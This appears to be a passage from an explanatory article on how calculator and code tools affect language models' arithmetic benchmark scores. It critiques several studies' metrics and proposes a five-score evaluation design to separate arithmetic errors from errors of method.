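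The last row of the table, which the researchers call an "oracle" condition, is even harder to interpret because the calculator returned the problem's final answer whatever the model entered. The researchers treat the gain of 37.1 points for Qwen3-4B as an upper limit on the points lost to computation errors, but the tool also gives the right answer when the model's method is wrong. For example, a model that enters 144 + 58 for the baker's problem gets 86, the correct answer to the problem. The tool could also disrupt a model that works in steps, because it returns 86 for 6 × 24 as well.

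The oracle condition is more useful as a test of whether a model passes on a result it has received. Qwen3-4B still answered 10.8% of the problems wrongly, and GPT-4.1-mini answered 17.8% wrongly, almost twice as many as it did with no tool.

### Two opposite mistakes

With a chain of thought, Qwen3-4B solved 79.4% of the problems that it got wrong with the calculator, so it was evidently able to find a suitable method for most of them. Its score of 52.1% with the calculator therefore doesn't show that it often chooses the wrong method, even though a calculator should rule out arithmetic errors. A low score with a tool is good evidence of poor reasoning only if the model can use the tool well.

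A high score doesn't necessarily reflect a model's own arithmetic, because the score can also rise when the model learns to call a calculator. The November 2026 experiments in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* show this effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B to imitate a larger teacher model, Qwen3-8B, on 6,000 arithmetic problems. The prompt told both models to call a calculator only when direct calculation risked an error. The teacher used it in just 7.2% of its answers.

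One form of training compared a small student model's choice for each token with that of its larger teacher, and the other compared their complete answers. Comparing complete answers led the student to call the calculator on nearly every problem, and it got almost everything right, outscoring its teacher. With token-by-token training, the student called the calculator less often and was much less accurate.

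Comparing complete answers favours calling because calls are short and predictable. Once a call has begun, both models agree on how to finish it, whereas they can disagree at many points in a written calculation. In effect, this training gives each possible next token a weight proportional to

(teacher's probability) × e⁻ᴰ

where D measures how much the student and teacher disagree about the rest of the answer. Suppose the teacher starts a call 7% of the time and a direct calculation 93% of the time, with D = 0.1 after starting a call and D = 5 after starting a direct calculation. The weights are then about 0.063 and 0.006, so the training pushes the student towards calling 91% of the time. These values of D are invented, but they show how a habit that is rare in the teacher can become dominant in the student.

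The student's near-perfect score doesn't show that it learned to add or multiply better. Someone comparing the two forms of training by accuracy alone could easily conclude that one taught arithmetic better. Reporting how often each student called the calculator prevents this mistake.

### Deciding when and how to call

Small models often mishandle tool calls. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested this on freshly generated problems in 44 tasks, from adding lists of numbers to Sudoku. Qwen2.5-3B, with 3 billion parameters, succeeded in 41.2% of its tool calls and interpreted results correctly 32.1% of the time. The success rate for calls was 68.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version and 94.2% for GPT-5. If each call succeeds independently, Qwen2.5-3B would complete all the calls in a three-call problem only 7% of the time.

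They also compared models with no tool, with a calculator and with the ability to run code. The table shows scores on the easiest group of tasks, which includes arithmetic, sorting and counting. "All tools" adds web search. None of these models is known to be small.

| Model | No tool | Calculator | Code | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 92.1% | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 58.3% | 62.4% | 71.8% | 96.2% |
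| Qwen2.5-72B | 80.3% | 81.4% | 84.2% | 86.8% |

The average gain from the calculator depends on the mix of tasks. For GPT-5, a calculator raised accuracy on multiplication from 82.4% to 98.2%, but made almost no difference to sorting (87.2% and 87.4%). Code helped with both, because a program can both multiply and sort lists.

The result for GPT-5-nano with all tools is suspicious because code added 13.5 points and web search alone added only 0.3, yet all the tools together added almost 38. In a separate experiment, Srivastava and colleagues raised the same model's score on easy tasks from 52% to 96% by letting it reason more. The scores with all tools also appear on the main leaderboard, where the GPT-5 models ran at maximum reasoning effort. Much of the gain that the researchers credit to tools may therefore come from longer reasoning.

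How a model uses code matters as well as when it does so. In *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) distinguish two styles. In the calculator style, the model reasons in words and uses Python only for computation or checking. In the algorithmic style, it turns the whole problem into a program. Neither style works best on every problem. For example, one task was to find the first ten-digit prime number in the decimals of π. A model that checked one group of digits at a time ran out of space, while one that wrote a single program to scan the digits found the answer.

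Another of their examples is less convincing. A program that tried to evaluate 1000! ÷ (800! × 2!) directly failed because the result was too large for Python's ordinary division. Cancelling 800! first solved the problem, but using Python's whole-number division (// instead of /) would have solved it too. The failure may therefore reflect a gap in the model's knowledge of Python more than a poor choice of style.

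Xu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on solutions in both styles, then trained it further to prefer the style that a larger model judged more suitable for each problem. They report how many answers contained code and how many of those were correct. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Test | Stage | Contains code | Contains code and is correct | Correct among answers with code |
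|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Both styles | 72.0% | 70.4% | 98% |
| GSM8K | Preferred style | 80.1% | 77.4% | 97% |
| MATH500 | Both styles | 64.0% | 58.2% | 91% |
| MATH500 | Preferred style | 70.5% | 63.2% | 90% |
| AIME 2024 | Both styles | 26.7% | 6.6% | 25% |
| AIME 2024 | Preferred style | 50.0% | 26.7% | 53% |

On GSM8K and MATH500 (a sample of 500 MATH problems), the second stage made the model write code more often, but its answers with code were no more accurate. On AIME 2024 they were more accurate, rising from 2 correct out of 8 to 8 out of 15, but the test has only 30 problems. The researchers describe a rise from 26.7% to 50.0% on this test as an improvement in accuracy, but these percentages are the share of answers that contain code.

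This way of scoring also makes the untrained model look far worse than it was. It scored 4.2% on GSM8K because it wrote code for only 4.2% of the problems, and correct answers without code did not count. Its score measures how often it wrote code and cannot be compared with an ordinary GSM8K score.

### When code replaces reasoning

Access to code can also change the method a model chooses. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) tested seven large models on 1,000 competition problems for which Python is helpful but not enough alone. With code, average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. Most models made fewer arithmetic errors but more logical errors and more unsupported assumptions. In a typical solution, the model searched numerically for the smallest value of an expression and reported the smallest it found, without proving that no smaller value existed.

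The decline in reasoning was modest. When both solutions were correct, GPT-5, acting as judge, preferred the one without code in 52.4% of comparisons on average. For two of the seven models, it preferred the solution with code. The researchers also read 70 correct solutions that their measures had flagged as risky, and found that code output had replaced necessary reasoning in 54.3% of them. This share applies only to solutions selected for signs of the problem.

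Whether a numerical search is a failure also depends on the task, since it is a poor substitute for a proof but often a sensible way to find a number. Instructions can matter too. When Fatahi Bayat and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to treat the results of code only as hints, the judge preferred its new solutions to its earlier code-assisted ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but the model's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

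None of these models is small, and GSM8K problems rarely call for a proof, but the study still gives a reason for caution when counting errors. If using code removes a model's arithmetic errors but introduces errors of logic, the errors in its solutions with code will overstate how often it chooses a bad method without code.

### A more informative set of scores

Measuring five scores on the same problems would separate most of these effects. The example values are for an imaginary model that has s = 0.7 and p = 0.95 on four-step problems and handles 93% of its calculator calls correctly. The score for a single expression is invented.

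| Score | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | Writes its own steps and results | 57% |
| Recomputed equations | Nothing new; a program corrects the results in the same solutions | 70% |
| Free tool use | Calls a calculator when it chooses | 52% |
| Expression only | Writes one expression for the whole problem, which a program evaluates | 50% |
| Bare calculation | Receives the correct calculations and must get all four right | 81% |

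The differences between them have separate meanings:

- *Recomputed equations minus no tool (13 points)* is the accuracy that the model loses through arithmetic errors in its written solutions.
- *Free tool use minus recomputed equations (−18 points)* is the effect of using the tool once arithmetic errors are out of the way. It includes the format, missing or faulty calls and miscopied results. It can be positive if seeing a correct result helps the model choose its next step.
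- *Free tool use minus no tool (−5 points)* is the practical effect of giving the model a calculator, and the sum of the first two differences.
- *Recomputed equations minus expression only (20 points)* shows how much written steps help the model find and express a method.

The bare calculation score can be used to check the other scores. If errors of method and calculation are independent, the score with no tool should equal the recomputed score multiplied by the bare calculation score, as it does here (0.70 × 0.81 = 0.57). A lower score with no tool would suggest that the model calculates worse inside a word problem than on plain sums. A higher one would suggest that its calculation errors fall mainly on problems where its method is also wrong.

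Arithmetic errors alone account for 13 of the 43 points that this model loses without a tool. Most comparisons report only the first and third scores, which for this model are 57% and 52%. A reader who saw only those two scores could reasonably conclude that arithmetic was not a problem.

Comparing a model's scores with and without a calculator is fair only if the model can write the same amount of reasoning in both cases. Researchers should also report how often the model calls the calculator and how many calls fail. They should repeat the tests with larger numbers or decimals, and present the bare calculations in more than one format. If the model needs extra training to use the calculator, the scores without it should come from a second copy of the model trained on the same solutions.
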